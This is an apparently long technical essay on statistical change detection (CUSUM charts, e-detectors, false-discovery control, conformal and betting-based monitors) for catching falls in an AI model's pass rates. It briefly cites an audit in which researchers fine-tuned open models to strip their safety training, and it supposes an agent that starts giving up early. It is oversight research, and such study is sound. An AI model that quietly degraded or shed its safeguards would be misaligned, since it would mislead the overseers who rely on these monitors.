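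The company's table shows how large this difference can be. If the baseline is 80% in every cell, the only projection is the overall pass rate multiplied by √200. A three-point fall in every cell moves the projection by 42 points. If answers are independent, the projection's standard deviation is 40 points, so the ratio of shift to standard deviation is 1.06, the same as for the ordinary pass rate. If instead half of the wordings get three points worse and the other half three points better, the projection doesn't change. The residual then contains a pattern with a singular value of 42, but the noise in a table of single pass-or-fail answers has a largest singular value of about 300. A standard result on random matrices implies that the change would become visible in the residual only at about 11 points per cell.

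Gong and colleagues set the control limit with the Brownian formula for a single score, using K = cσ_T and the same overshoot correction. The first fraction in their corrected equation should be Ω²/(2c²σ_T²), but the printed version leaves c unsquared, which appears to be a misprint. With c = 0.01, a chart designed from the printed version for an ARL0 of 200 would have an ARL0 of about 20,000.

The method assumes that the baseline table is known and has low rank, that the noise has the same distribution before and after the change, and that the T² values satisfy the functional central limit theorem. Part of the theory behind the residual singular values also assumes that the noise is independent from cell to cell, although the procedure is meant for correlated data.

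In simulations with tables of 100 rows and 200 columns, the target ARL0 was 200 and the actual averages ranged from 197 to 208, for normal and exponential noise alike. Those figures come from the same simulated data that supplied the parameters, so they are a lenient test. The closest competitor was ST-SSD, which separates each image into a background, an anomaly and noise. These are the average numbers of images before an alarm when the change was present from the start:

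| Shape of the change | Low-rank procedure | ST-SSD |
|---|---|---|
| Small block of 36 cells, large shift | 15–22 | 75–90 |
| Rings, normal noise | 26–29 | 20–24 |
| Rings, exponential noise | 39–48 | 20–27 |
| Waves | 5–17 | 30–41 |
| Chessboard, like the baseline | 1.7–2.9 | 1.5–1.9 |

Two other methods took about 130 to 220 images to raise an alarm for every shape, which in most cases was little better than waiting for a false alarm. One averages the cells within fixed regions, so the rises and falls inside a region largely cancelled out.

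The trials on real data had mixed results. Images of the sun did not have low rank, so Gong and colleagues cut them into patches, which reduced the rank to about ten. The procedure then detected both solar flares in a series of 300 images without a false alarm. In 3D printing, with only about 40 images for training, it detected one defect immediately and another after 12 images, while ST-SSD detected both but gave false alarms. In all these trials, the procedure monitored the difference between consecutive images to remove a slowly changing background. Monitoring differences suits a sudden flare but not a lasting fall in quality, which would appear in a chart of daily changes only on the day it happened.

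### Would a table of AI scores have low rank?

In most probe sets, each prompt belongs to only one task, so a table of prompts by tasks would have empty cells. To fill every cell, the company would need a design such as using the same wordings for every task or sending the same prompts to several regions.

Low rank is plausible for such a table if a few general abilities explain most of the differences between cells. It is less plausible if the model fails on particular combinations, such as one kind of legal question only when it is asked in Thai. Gong and colleagues did not test the assumption on AI scores, and their rule for choosing r would not reveal that it was wrong. The rule keeps enough patterns to account for 90% of the sum of squared singular values. If the cells average 80% with a standard deviation of 15 points, a table with 80% in every cell accounts for nearly 97% of that sum,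 so the rule would set r to 1 whatever else the table contained.

The company could subtract the overall average and then examine the remaining patterns. With 100 days of independent pass-or-fail answers, it could distinguish these patterns from noise only if they typically exceeded about two points per cell.

The projections miss some changes when there are too few patterns, but too many patterns add noise, which Gong and colleagues warn can lead to missed changes or false alarms. They suggest using fewer patterns (a smaller r) when the data are noisy and the training set is small.

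### The largest score, the total or a cluster

Another approach is to run a CUSUM on each score and combine the results. The company can raise an alarm when the largest CUSUM reaches a limit, which is the same as running separate charts with a common limit. It can also raise an alarm when the sum of the CUSUMs reaches a limit, as Yajun Mei proposed in 2010.

Whether it is better to watch the largest fall or the total depends on how many scores change. With 100 independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, the largest fall on a normal day is about 2.5, and the total has a standard deviation of 10. If one score falls by 4, it stands out, but the total moves by only 4. If every score falls by 0.3, the total moves by 30, but the largest fall only increases to about 2.8.

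Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared six more elaborate methods on 100 simulated streams, of which 1, 25, 50 or all 100 changed. They kept the total strength of the change constant and set each method's ARL0 to about 1,000. Methods that discount weak evidence from individual streams were fastest when one stream changed, but lost their advantage as more streams changed. A method that estimates all the shifts together and shrinks the estimates (James–Stein estimation) improved as the change spread. They suggest running one method of each kind in parallel, but leave analysis of the combination to future work.

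Not knowing how each score will move is expensive. When the shifts in p scores are unknown, the smallest possible worst-case delay is proportional to

log(ARL0) + (p/2) log log(ARL0),

apart from a constant. For an ARL0 of 550 and 100 scores, the first term is 6.3 and the second is 92. This result holds only in the limit of a very large ARL0, so the numbers are not a forecast. They do suggest that the company would gain more by reducing the number of scores, or by deciding in advance which patterns of change to look for, than by accepting more false alarms.

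An outbreak usually affects neighbouring districts, so disease surveillance charts look for a shift in clusters of adjacent places instead of in every possible combination of places. Liu reviews several CUSUMs of this kind, including distribution-free ones, and points out that they allow for correlation between places but assume none over time. Their calculations can be slow because new data arrive less often than images from a production line. A company that knows which servers share a data centre could define clusters in the same way. To cluster prompts, it would first need a measure of their similarity, and the chart would be slow to detect a fault that affected prompts the measure rated as dissimilar.

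### Saying which scores have changed

An alarm that some score has changed may not be enough. If the company wants to alert its coding team but not its writing team, it needs a list of the affected scores, and some entries may be wrong. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of wrong entries in such a list, with the share counted as zero if the list is empty.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that this measure conflicts with ARL0. If ARL0 is finite, an unchanged system will eventually give an alarm. Every entry in the list is then wrong, so the FDR is 100%, even if the alarm took 10,000 observations. Limiting the FDR on each fixed day does not prevent false alarms over time. In their simulation of 100 unchanged streams, an existing method kept the FDR near 5% on each of the days they checked, but gave at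 least one false report within 400 observations in 91% of runs. Halme and Koivunen describe methods that limit the FDR for all time by running CUSUMs with rising thresholds, which makes late changes slow to detect.

As a compromise, Dandapanthula and Ramdas limit the FDR divided by the expected monitoring time. If this ratio is at most α, a user who monitors for 400 observations can keep the FDR below 5% by setting α = 0.05/400, and may stop at any point before then. Their procedure, called e-d-BH, keeps an e-detector for each of the p scores. It finds the largest number r for which at least r detectors have reached

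p/(αr),

and reports the r scores with the most evidence. For 100 scores over 400 observations, one score alone needs a value of 800,000, but ten together need only 80,000 each. A simpler version, e-d-Bonferroni, always requires 800,000 and limits the expected number of wrong entries.

They compared both with separate charts that made no allowance for the number of streams, and with SHEREF, a method that limits the FDR on each fixed day. The simulation used 100 independent normal streams, of which 10 or 50 shifted by half a standard deviation:

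| Method | False alarm within 400 observations if nothing changes | Delay until it lists 80% of 10 changes | Delay until it lists 80% of 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| SHEREF | 6% | 77 | 68 |
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |

e-d-BH reduced the chance of a false alarm from 97% to 3% but took 9 to 24 more observations to list most of the changes.

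The guarantee allows the scores to be correlated, but each e-detector must remain valid given the history of all the scores. This can fail when one score helps predict another. If a provider's problems always reach a server in Ireland a day before one in Virginia, yesterday's score in Ireland helps predict today's score in Virginia. A detector built only from Virginia's own history may then be invalid.

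Identifying which scores have changed takes more evidence than raising a general alarm. Weak evidence from several scores can together show that something has changed, but naming a particular score requires evidence from that score itself. When Dandapanthula and Ramdas set both kinds of method to an ARL0 of 1,000, the methods that only raised a general alarm usually detected changes faster, especially when many streams changed.

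For the company's 20 tasks, a 90-day contract and an FDR of 5%, the threshold would be 36,000/r. Suppose the scores are independent from day to day and normally distributed, and one task shifts by 1.06 standard deviations. A detector designed for that shift would need about 19 days to reach 36,000. If five tasks shifted together, the threshold would fall to 7,200 and their detectors would need about 16 days. A company that monitored only one task would need about 13 days.

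## Can any false-alarm guarantee be exact?

Dandapanthula and Ramdas run an e-detector on each stream, and its false-alarm bound holds for any number of observations. The Brownian limit H has no such bound. For any one distribution with a finite Ω², its ARL0 gets close to the target as the target grows, but how large the target must be depends on the distribution, which the company doesn't know. An exact guarantee would have to cover every possible distribution, and for some kinds of score that is impossible.

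### What Bahadur and Savage ruled out

Suppose an AI agent's sessions have cost $2 on average, and the company wants to know if the average falls, because that might mean the agent has started giving up early. If every session now costs $1, a test that uses 1,000 sessions should detect the drop.

But an unchanged agent could produce the same data. Its sessions might cost $1 each, except for one in a million, which costs $1,000,001. The average is then exactly $2, but a sample of 1,000 sessions has only a 0.1% chance of including an expensive one. A test that detects the real fall 90% of the time must therefore also raise a false alarm almost 90% of the time for this unchanged agent.

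Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, showed that any test that keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% for every distribution with a finite mean has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given change in the mean. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the result for confidence intervals. An interval for the mean that is valid for every such distribution has infinite expected length, whichever of these distributions the data come from.

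Limiting the scores removes the difficulty, and a limit on one side can be enough. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, construct exact tests for a rise in the mean of nonnegative scores, with no cap on their size or variance. These tests suit session costs, which cannot be negative. A rise from $2 to $3 could be hidden only if a third of the sessions cost nothing, and the company would see those sessions. To detect a fall in the average cost, the company would need an upper limit, such as a spending cap per session.

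Pass rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the pass rate fell from 80% to 77% on most days, the average could stay at 80% only if about 13% of days had a perfect score, which would soon show up in the data.

### A bet against "no change"

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build exact guarantees from bets. For the running example, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each graded answer. A correct answer multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.9625 and a wrong one multiplies it by 1.15. While the model passes 80% of the time, the average multiplier is

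0.8 × 0.9625 + 0.2 × 1.15 = 0.77 + 0.23 = 1,

so the gambler has no expected profit. The two multipliers are 77/80 and 23/20, the ratios of each outcome's probability after the three-point drop to its probability before. At a pass rate of 77%, a typical day has 154 passes and multiplies the wealth by 1.72. A typical normal day has 160 passes and multiplies it by 0.59. Occasional bad days bring the in-control average back up to 1.

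If the gambler placed only one bet, on the first day, and the change came after 100 normal days, the gambler would need roughly another 97 days at 77% to get back to $1. The gambler therefore receives a new dollar every morning and starts a separate bet with it, so there is one bet for each possible date of change.

The company can combine these bets in two ways. The CUSUM form takes the largest one and the Shiryaev–Roberts form takes their total. Neither requires keeping track of every bet. If L is the day's multiplier, the updates are

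largest bet = L × max(previous largest, 1),

total = L × (previous total + 1),

with both starting at zero. Four days might go like this:

| Day | Passes out of 200 | Multiplier L | Largest bet | Total of all bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 154 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 150 | 3.51 | 6.04 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 155 | 1.44 | 8.70 | 20.3 |

For an ARL0 of at least 550 days, the company raises an alarm when its chosen number reaches 550.

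Taking logarithms shows that the CUSUM form is Page's chart, because the multiplication becomes addition and the minimum of 1 becomes a reset at zero. In percentage points, the chart has an allowance of about 1.47 and a control limit of about 17.7. The normal approximation gave a limit of about 12 points for nearly the same allowance, so the main practical difference is this chart's higher limit.

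### Why the average wait is at least 1/α

The three-step proof uses 1/α for the limit, M for the total of all bets and T for the day of the alarm.

1. While nothing has changed, L averages at most 1 whatever happened earlier. The expected total tomorrow is therefore at most today's total plus 1, the new dollar.
2. The total can then grow by no more than $1 a day on average, so by the day of the alarm E[M_T] ≤ E[T]. If there is some chance that the alarm never comes, E[T] is infinite and there is nothing to prove.
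3. At the alarm, M_T is at least 1/α. Hence 1/α ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T], and E[T] is ARL0.

The largest bet never exceeds the total, so it reaches the limit no earlier than the total does, and the bound also holds for the CUSUM form. An e-detector is any non-negative process that satisfies the inequality in the second step for every stopping rule. The proof does not require a limit theorem or an estimate of σ or Ω².

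The guarantee is exact in that it holds for any target, but ARL0 will usually exceed 550. With independent answers, a standard approximation gives about 1,000 days for the total and 3,500 for the largest bet, and this surplus comes with slower detection. Shin and colleagues recommend the total because, with the same limit, it never raises its alarm later than the largest bet. The bound also limits early false alarms. By the inequality that Ramdas studies, the chance of one in the first 30 days is at most 30/550, or 5.5%.

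If the company doesn't know how large a shift to expect, it can split each dollar among bets designed for different shifts, because the average of several e-detectors is still an e-detector. It can't simply choose whichever bet has done best so far, because the best of many fair bets shows a profit by luck alone.

Shin and colleagues tried such a mixture on eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball results. They assumed that before any improvement the team's expected points difference, given its earlier games, was at most −1, and that no game would be decided by more than 80 points. They set the limit at 1,000 games. The total raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, in the season when the star player LeBron James returned to the team. The largest bet raised one eleven months later.

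### The condition, and how correlation breaks it

If the next answer passes with probability p given the past, the average multiplier is 1 + 0.1875 × (0.8 − p), which is at most 1 exactly when p is at least 0.8. The guarantee therefore requires that *the expected score given the past never falls below the baseline* while the system is in control.

This is a weaker assumption than independence. Zhu and Duchi rank the possible assumptions from independent scores with a common distribution to scores that satisfy only a condition on the mean given the past. Betting methods cover this last and broadest class. The variance may change from day to day, and the pass rate may rise to 90% for a month and come back, but it may not dip below 80% in a way that is predictable from past scores.

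A fixed probe set does no harm if the company updates the chart only once a day, even though its harder prompts always have less than an 80% chance of passing and so seem to violate the condition. When the 200 pass probabilities average 80%, the prompts' expected multipliers average 1. If the answers are also independent, the day's expected multiplier is the product of those 200 expected multipliers, which is at most 1 because non-negative numbers that average 1 never have a product above 1.

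Correlation between answers on the same day does cause harm. Suppose a shared influence, such as server load, moves the underlying pass rate up and down around 80% with a standard deviation of two points. The day's multiplier then averages about 1.3 instead of 1, because the product gains more on a bad day than it loses on a good one. The company can avoid this by betting once a day on the share of wrong answers, f, and multiplying its wealth by

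1 + λ(f/0.2 − 1),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. Shin and colleagues use this form for bounded scores. Its average depends only on the expected value of f, so correlation within the day no longer matters, though the wealth grows more slowly after a real fall.

Correlation from one day to the next invalidates both versions. If the long-run average pass rate is 80% and the lag-one correlation is 0.5, a day at 76% lowers the next day's expected pass rate to 78%, and a bet on wrong answers then has a positive expected return. The expected pass rate is below 80% on about half of all days, even though the long-run average has not changed.

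In the weekly cache example from earlier, the company grades the same 200 answers seven days in a row, so each day's multiplier is the same. If 151 or fewer pass, a new bet grows from $1 to more than $550 within those seven days. An unchanged model produces such a sample about 7% of the time, so it raises a false alarm about every fourteen weeks or sooner, even though the limit was meant to guarantee eighteen months.

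The company could lower the baseline to the worst level it expects in ordinary conditions. If slow servers sometimes reduce the expected pass rate to 78%, betting against 78% restores the guarantee. But a real fall to 77% is then only one point below that baseline.

A cruder exact guarantee holds under any correlation between days. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) considers a chart that raises an alarm whenever the day's p-value is α or less. As long as each p-value is valid for its own day, the chance of a false alarm within m days is at most mα, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances. Adding up the chances of no alarm by each day gives an ARL0 of at least (1/α + 1)/2. A daily test at a level of 1 in 1,099 would guarantee an ARL0 of at least 550 days. However, this is the daily test described at the start,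 which does not use data from earlier days.

### Which assumption suits which stream

The e-detector and the Brownian limit allow different departures from independence. The Brownian limit allows correlation between days if it fades fast enough for Ω² to be finite and the company knows Ω². The e-detector allows the distribution to keep changing if the expected next score, given the past, is never below the baseline. When that expected score always equals the baseline, scores on different days are uncorrelated and Ω² equals σ², so the e-detector excludes the correlation that Ω² was introduced to measure.

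There is a strong case for using the Brownian limit on live traffic. Sessions, outages and faulty servers make the scores correlated, and in Kim and colleagues' simulations the limit mostly erred on the safe side by 6% to 27%, even with strong correlation. This error is small compared with the damage from the cache. But to use the limit, the company has to estimate Ω² from a short reference period, and nothing in the data guarantees that the estimate is close.

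A probe set without a cache suits the e-detector better. Each run draws fresh answers to the same prompts, so random variation in one day's score doesn't carry over to the next. If the company bets on the daily share of wrong answers, it can ignore the shape and variance of the score distribution. It can also show the proof to a customer or regulator, who would need to accept only one assumption, about the expected score. A month-long server problem would break that assumption, so the company should still check its reference data for correlation.

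Both methods need an accurate baseline. If the unchanged model's true pass rate is 79%, the CUSUM form of the bet on single answers has an ARL0 of about 140 days, although its limit is 550. The Cavaliers example avoids this problem because Shin and colleagues chose the line of −1 instead of estimating it. A company whose contract promises a pass rate of at least 80% can likewise use 80% as its line. An alarm at 79% is then correct, because the service is below the promised level. But if the company wants to know whether the model has changed, it needs a bet that doesn't rely on a known baseline.

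### Betting without a known baseline

When the old version of a model is still available, it can serve as the baseline. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to both versions and score both answers between 0 and 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The wealth is then multiplied by

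1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(current model's score).

If the two versions behave alike, the difference averages zero whatever φ is. A disturbance that affects both equally, such as a slow server, gives the bet no expected profit, so this design also removes one source of trouble with correlation.

Richter and colleagues limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% instead of controlling ARL0. They fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and saved ten intermediate versions of each. Within 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each unchanged model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. Starting a new bet every day would turn the test into an e-detector, but the company would have to pay for two sets of answers, and the provider would have to keep the old version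 running unchanged.

A conformal test martingale also avoids the need for a known baseline, because it uses only the ranks of the scores. It gives each new score a p-value based on its rank among all scores so far, with ties broken at random. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler then bets that the p-values will be small. For example, each p-value p could multiply the gambler's wealth by 1/(2√p), which is 5 at p = 0.01 and ½ at p = 1, and averages exactly 1 when p is uniform.

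*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses such bets in CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts charts. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) proves that the CUSUM version is valid but shows that a variant using e-values instead of p-values may not be.

The guarantee requires no baseline, no variance and no limits on the scores, but it does require exchangeability, which is a strong assumption. Exchangeability excludes correlation that fades with time and harmless changes such as a temporary rise in the pass rate. The ranks also adapt to a fault, as a self-starting chart does, so a fault that begins soon after monitoring starts can come to look normal.

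*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without exchangeability, using forecasting models that predict 96 steps ahead and keep learning after deployment. Forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are strongly correlated. In a simulation without any change, at most 5% of runs, or three in 60, should ever have crossed the limit. Two or three did when each forecast had fresh targets, but 58 or 59 did when the targets overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the scoring rule was fixed at the correct values.

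All 180 runs on five real data streams crossed the alarm threshold, although the guarantee would have allowed only nine on average. Genuine changes in the data may explain some of those crossings, but they cannot explain the crossings in the simulation. A company would make the same mistake if it ranked its seven-day moving averages.

### Learning what to bet on

All these bets need a score that somebody chose in advance, and a change in free text may affect none of the chosen scores. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler keep changing the score. Before each new text or image arrives, their method uses the earlier ones to guess when a change might have happened and what it was. It then trains a classifier to tell items before that date from items after it. The return on the bet is

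r = classifier's score for the new item − its average score on a calibration set,

where the calibration set consists of m items from before monitoring began. The total of all bets becomes (previous total + 1) × (1 + λr), with λ = 0.5 in their experiments.

Choosing the classifier from past data does not weaken the guarantee, because the gambler commits to it before seeing the next item. But estimating the classifier's normal average makes the guarantee inexact. The proof shows only that ARL0 is at least 1/α in the limit as m grows, and it gives no rate of convergence. It also requires that the items be independent, the scores be bounded, the classifiers come from a class that isn't too complex, and the gambler never look at the calibration set when choosing a classifier.

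In simulations with 2,000 unchanged streams per setting, Zhou and colleagues found that ARL0 exceeded its target in every setting except a calibration set of ten with a target of 10,000. They chose m = 30. With that choice and a limit of 300, false alarms came at about the same times as they did for a detector that knew the true average.

These results average over many calibration sets, but a user has only one. For the fixed score in the simulation, the calibration average is at least one standard error too low in about one set in six. By a rough calculation, ARL0 is then about 120 observations or less instead of 300. This risk is presumably smaller when the classifier keeps changing, because its errors are not always in the same direction.

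Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the bet. One trains the classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a text or an image. Another asks a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to propose yes-or-no questions whose answers seem to be changing. A third averages the two detectors. The fixed monitors were conformal test martingales with scores chosen in advance. There were three datasets:

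| Data | What changed | Fastest adaptive monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Questions, then the average of the two |
| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or with white crowns from 30% to 95% | Average of the two, then questions |
| Clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe | The vendor updated the model | Average of the two and embeddings |

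On the reviews, the question-based monitor was only slightly slower to detect the change than one built with the true direction of the change. It soon found relevant questions, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor based on a written description of the same change was slow, so even a correct guess about what will change may be hard to turn into a good score.

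The scribe data came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. An AI system drafts the notes and clinicians correct them. Each observation was the set of corrections to one note. The vendor updated the system on 25 February 2026 to improve its performance for rheumatology, but did not disclose exactly what it changed. Every adaptive monitor detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones.

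The questions also helped to explain it. For example, the share of notes in which the clinician removed unnecessary sections fell from 86% to 54%. This matched the rheumatologists' impression that the drafts had become better organised and contained less unnecessary material. It is less clear whether the drafts also became more accurate. After the update, answers to one question showed fewer missing or incorrect treatment details, but answers to another showed more corrections of inaccurate information. The language model that answers the questions must stay the same because, as with any judge, changes to it can cause false alarms.

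The trial provides little evidence about false alarms on notes in their natural order. Zhou and colleagues built each stream by drawing notes at random, first from the 60 days before the update and then from the 60 days after it. Random drawing removes the correlation that arises when one clinician writes several notes in a row or a patient returns for a follow-up. They also measured ARL0 only on the reviews and photographs, not for the question-based monitor, whose validity they inferred from its design. A hospital could test whether the order of notes affects false alarms by running the monitor on old notes from a period without updates, once in the order clinicians wrote them and once in random order, and comparing the number of alarms.

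## How quickly would a real shift be caught?

An e-detector's guarantee holds for any target, but its higher limit delays the alarm. To judge whether the guarantee is worth the delay, the company needs to know how long each chart would take to detect a fall from 80% to 77%.

### From control limit to delay

The Brownian approximation behind the control limit also gives the delay. Before the change, the sum drifts down by K a day. After a fall of δ, it drifts up by d = δ − K a day. Putting d in place of −K in the earlier equation for the expected wait, with the same correction for overshoot, gives

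delay ≈ (Ω²/2d²) [exp(−y) − 1 + y], where y = 2d(H + 1.166Ω)/Ω².

Gong and colleagues take the same formula, without the correction, from the 2007 chart. When y is large, exp(−y) is negligible and the formula simplifies to

delay ≈ (H + 1.166Ω)/d − Ω²/2d².

The delay before a shift is caught is the distance to the limit divided by the speed at which the sum climbs. The reset shortens this delay slightly because it keeps the sum from falling below zero if a few lucky days follow the change.

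In the running example, a three-point fall is about 1.06σ. With k = 0.1, d is 0.96σ, H + 1.166σ is about 13.4σ and y is about 26, so the delay is about 13.5 daily runs. The same calculation for other falls, always with H set for an ARL0 of 550 days, gives these delays in days:

| Fall in the pass rate | k = 0.1 | k = 0.53 | k = 0.1, lag-one correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 45 | 62 | 88 |
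| 2 points | 21 | 17 | 42 |
| 3 points | 13.5 | 8.5 | 28 |
| 6 points | 6.5 | 3 | 14 |

Tuning the allowance to a three-point fall speeds up detection by five days when the fall is that large, but delays it by more than two weeks when the fall is only one point. Either chart is much faster than the strict daily test, which would take roughly a month to detect a three-point fall at the same rate of false alarms.

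Correlation doubles the delay because the company must raise H from 12.3σ to 26.2σ. If the company kept H at 12.3σ, it would still detect the fall in about 13 days but would also get a false alarm about every 96 days.

These figures assume the sum is at zero when the change happens. In a chart that has been running for a while, ordinary noise has usually raised the sum a little, so the alarm comes about three days sooner with k = 0.1 and about one day sooner with k = 0.53. The delay also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about four days under either allowance for a three-point fall and independent scores.

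A change may also raise or lower the variance of the scores. Gong and colleagues derive a delay inversely proportional to the new Ω², but their approximation holds only when y is small. For the company, doubling Ω² after the change would shorten the delay only from 13.5 days to about 13. The variance before the change affects the delay far more, because it determines H.

### Why rarer false alarms cost so little

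Because ARL0 grows exponentially with H and the delay only linearly, the delay grows with the logarithm of ARL0. For a large ARL0, the threshold formula gives

H + 1.166Ω ≈ (Ω²/2K) × log(2K² × ARL0/Ω²).

Dividing by d turns this distance into days, so the delay is roughly (Ω²/2Kd) × log(ARL0) plus a constant. When the model is unchanged, the CUSUM can reach H only through a run of bad luck long enough to overcome its downward drift. Raising H by one point makes such a run less likely by a constant factor, but it delays detection of a degraded model by only a fixed number of days, because that model's CUSUM drifts upwards.

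With k = 0.53, the delay for a three-point fall is about 4.6 days at an ARL0 of 55, 8.5 days at 550 and 12.5 days at 5,500. Going from one false alarm every eighteen months to one every fifteen years adds four days. With the smaller allowance, k = 0.1, the limit has to rise further, so the same change lengthens the delay more, from 13.5 days to about 24.

The size of the shift matters much more. With K set to half the shift, the factor in front of the logarithm is 2Ω²/δ², so halving the shift quadruples that factor.

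### The price of an exact guarantee

To compare a calibrated CUSUM with an e-detector, suppose both update after every graded answer. An ARL0 of 550 days is then 110,000 answers. Both charts can use the bet from the last section, which multiplies the gambler's wealth by 77/80 after a pass and by 23/20 after a fail. At a pass rate of 77%, the log of that wealth grows by an average of about 0.0027 per answer.

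The calibrated chart raises its alarm when the largest bet reaches about 300, a limit that comes from the Brownian approximation. The CUSUM e-detector has to wait until that bet reaches 1/α, or 110,000. For both, the delay in answers is roughly (log of the limit − 1)/0.0027. All the figures below are approximations and assume independent answers:

| Chart | Answers until the alarm | Days at 200 answers a day |
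|---|---|---|
| Calibrated CUSUM | 1,750 | 9 |
| CUSUM e-detector, limit 1/α | 3,900 | 20 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector, limit 1/α | 1,900 | 9.5 |

The CUSUM e-detector is slow because the proven bound is far below its true ARL0, which would be about 42 million answers, or more than 500 years. The Shiryaev–Roberts form adds up all the bets, and their expected total grows by exactly one dollar per answer while the pass rate is 80%. So its true ARL0 is only slightly above 110,000, and it loses little time in catching a shift.

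The company can also reduce the loss by starting a new bet only once a day, as in the last section. The limit for the same 550 days is then 550 instead of 110,000. The largest bet would reach it in about 12 days, and the total would reach it in a little over 10 days.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection (2026)* constructs e-detectors for several problems, including a shift in the mean of bounded scores. It proves that, under suitable assumptions, their delay approaches the smallest possible when ARL0 is very large, so this kind of guarantee need not slow detection much.

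If the assumption behind the guarantee fails, however, raising the limit does not prevent false alarms. Han and colleagues ran CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts e-detectors on p-values from 405 runs of their self-adapting forecasting models, with no deliberately introduced change. Both detectors raised an alarm in every run, even with a limit of 100,000. For 135 of these runs, the researchers also restarted the Shiryaev–Roberts detector after each alarm, with a limit of 10,000, and the median run produced 320 alarms.

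The delay in days depends on the company's budget. At 1,000 answers a day, the company could collect the same 1,750 answers in less than two days.

Repeating a fixed set of probe prompts makes each answer more informative, because the pass rate no longer varies with the difficulty of each day's questions. For example, if 150 of the company's prompts pass 98% of the time and the other 50 pass 26%, the average is still 80%, but the daily standard deviation is 1.8 points instead of 2.8. With the allowance again set to half the shift, the chart would detect a three-point fall in about four days, or 800 answers.

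A chart that estimates σ from daily pass rates benefits from this precision automatically, but the bet with fixed multipliers does not, because its average growth depends only on the number of passes. To benefit, the gambler would have to bet differently on easy and hard prompts. The precision applies only to these 200 prompts, so a change that affects other questions may not show up in them.

### A classifier that reads mammograms

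The closest trial to the company's situation is *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (2024), by Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, mainly scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration. They ran two-sided CUSUM charts on simulated scores and on an AI system that looks for cancer in mammograms.

They began with normally distributed scores whose mean fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then produced a fall of the same size in the AUC of a small neural network. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. These are the averages, in days, over 1,000 simulated runs:

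| Limit and allowance | Delay, normal scores | Delay, classifier AUC | Time between false alarms, normal scores | Time between false alarms, classifier AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 4σ, k = 0.6 | 26.5 | 25.7 | 404 | 468 |
| H = 5σ, k = 0.6 | 37.2 | 39.4 | 1,251 | 474 |
| H = 4σ, k = 1 | 184 | 160 | 8,197 | 1,038 |
| H = 5σ, k = 1 | 424 | 387 | 62,519 | 9,935 |

The delay formula gives 26.7, 38, 179 and 415 days, all within 3% of the delays for the normal scores. The classifier's delays are similar, but in three of the four rows its false alarms are between two and a half and eight times as frequent. This is expected if daily AUC values don't follow a bell curve. A real shift moves the sum steadily whatever the shape of the distribution, while a false alarm with a large allowance depends on a few extreme days. Unexpectedly, raising H from 4σ to 5σ at k = 0.6 hardly changed the interval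 between false alarms, when it should have made them much rarer.

The allowances were also large for this shift. A fall of 0.03 is 0.6σ, so the usual rule would give k = 0.3. By the formula, that would reduce the delay in the second row from about 37 days to 28 at the same false-alarm rate.

For the mammograms, Prathapan and colleagues used 12,800 patients known not to have cancer and processed 100 exams a day. After 60 days, they applied a filter that removed noise from the images, as a clinic might after changing its software. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that the system correctly clears, rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, an increase of about 1.6 standard deviations. Over 1,000 repetitions, a chart with H = 5σ and k = 0.5 detected the change after 4.1 days on average and gave a false alarm about every 990 days. With H = 4σ, detection took 3.1 days on average, and false alarms came about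 every 285 days.

The evidence on delay is good. Observed delays were about 1.2 days shorter than theory predicted for every setting, probably in large part because the count starts at zero on the first changed day. The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Each run had only 60 days before the change, so the longest false-alarm interval in the results, 14,979 days, is based on about four false alarms. Drawing exams at random also removed any correlation between days, and the charts used the correct baseline instead of one estimated from a short reference period.

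The trial monitored only specificity because the data contained too few cancers to monitor how often the model missed them. A filter that blurred tumours could also raise specificity, so a chart like this one could detect the change without showing that it was harmful.

### Language models, with and without correct answers

Trials on language models have mostly controlled the chance of ever raising a false alarm rather than ARL0, so their delays are not directly comparable with the company's. One of the earliest, a 2024 audit by Richter and colleagues, compares a model's answers with those of an earlier version. They tested a change in translation quality by replacing Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages. The average translation score rose from 0.17 to 0.30, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. The company would take half a day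 to receive that many prompts, but the change was far larger than a three-point fall.

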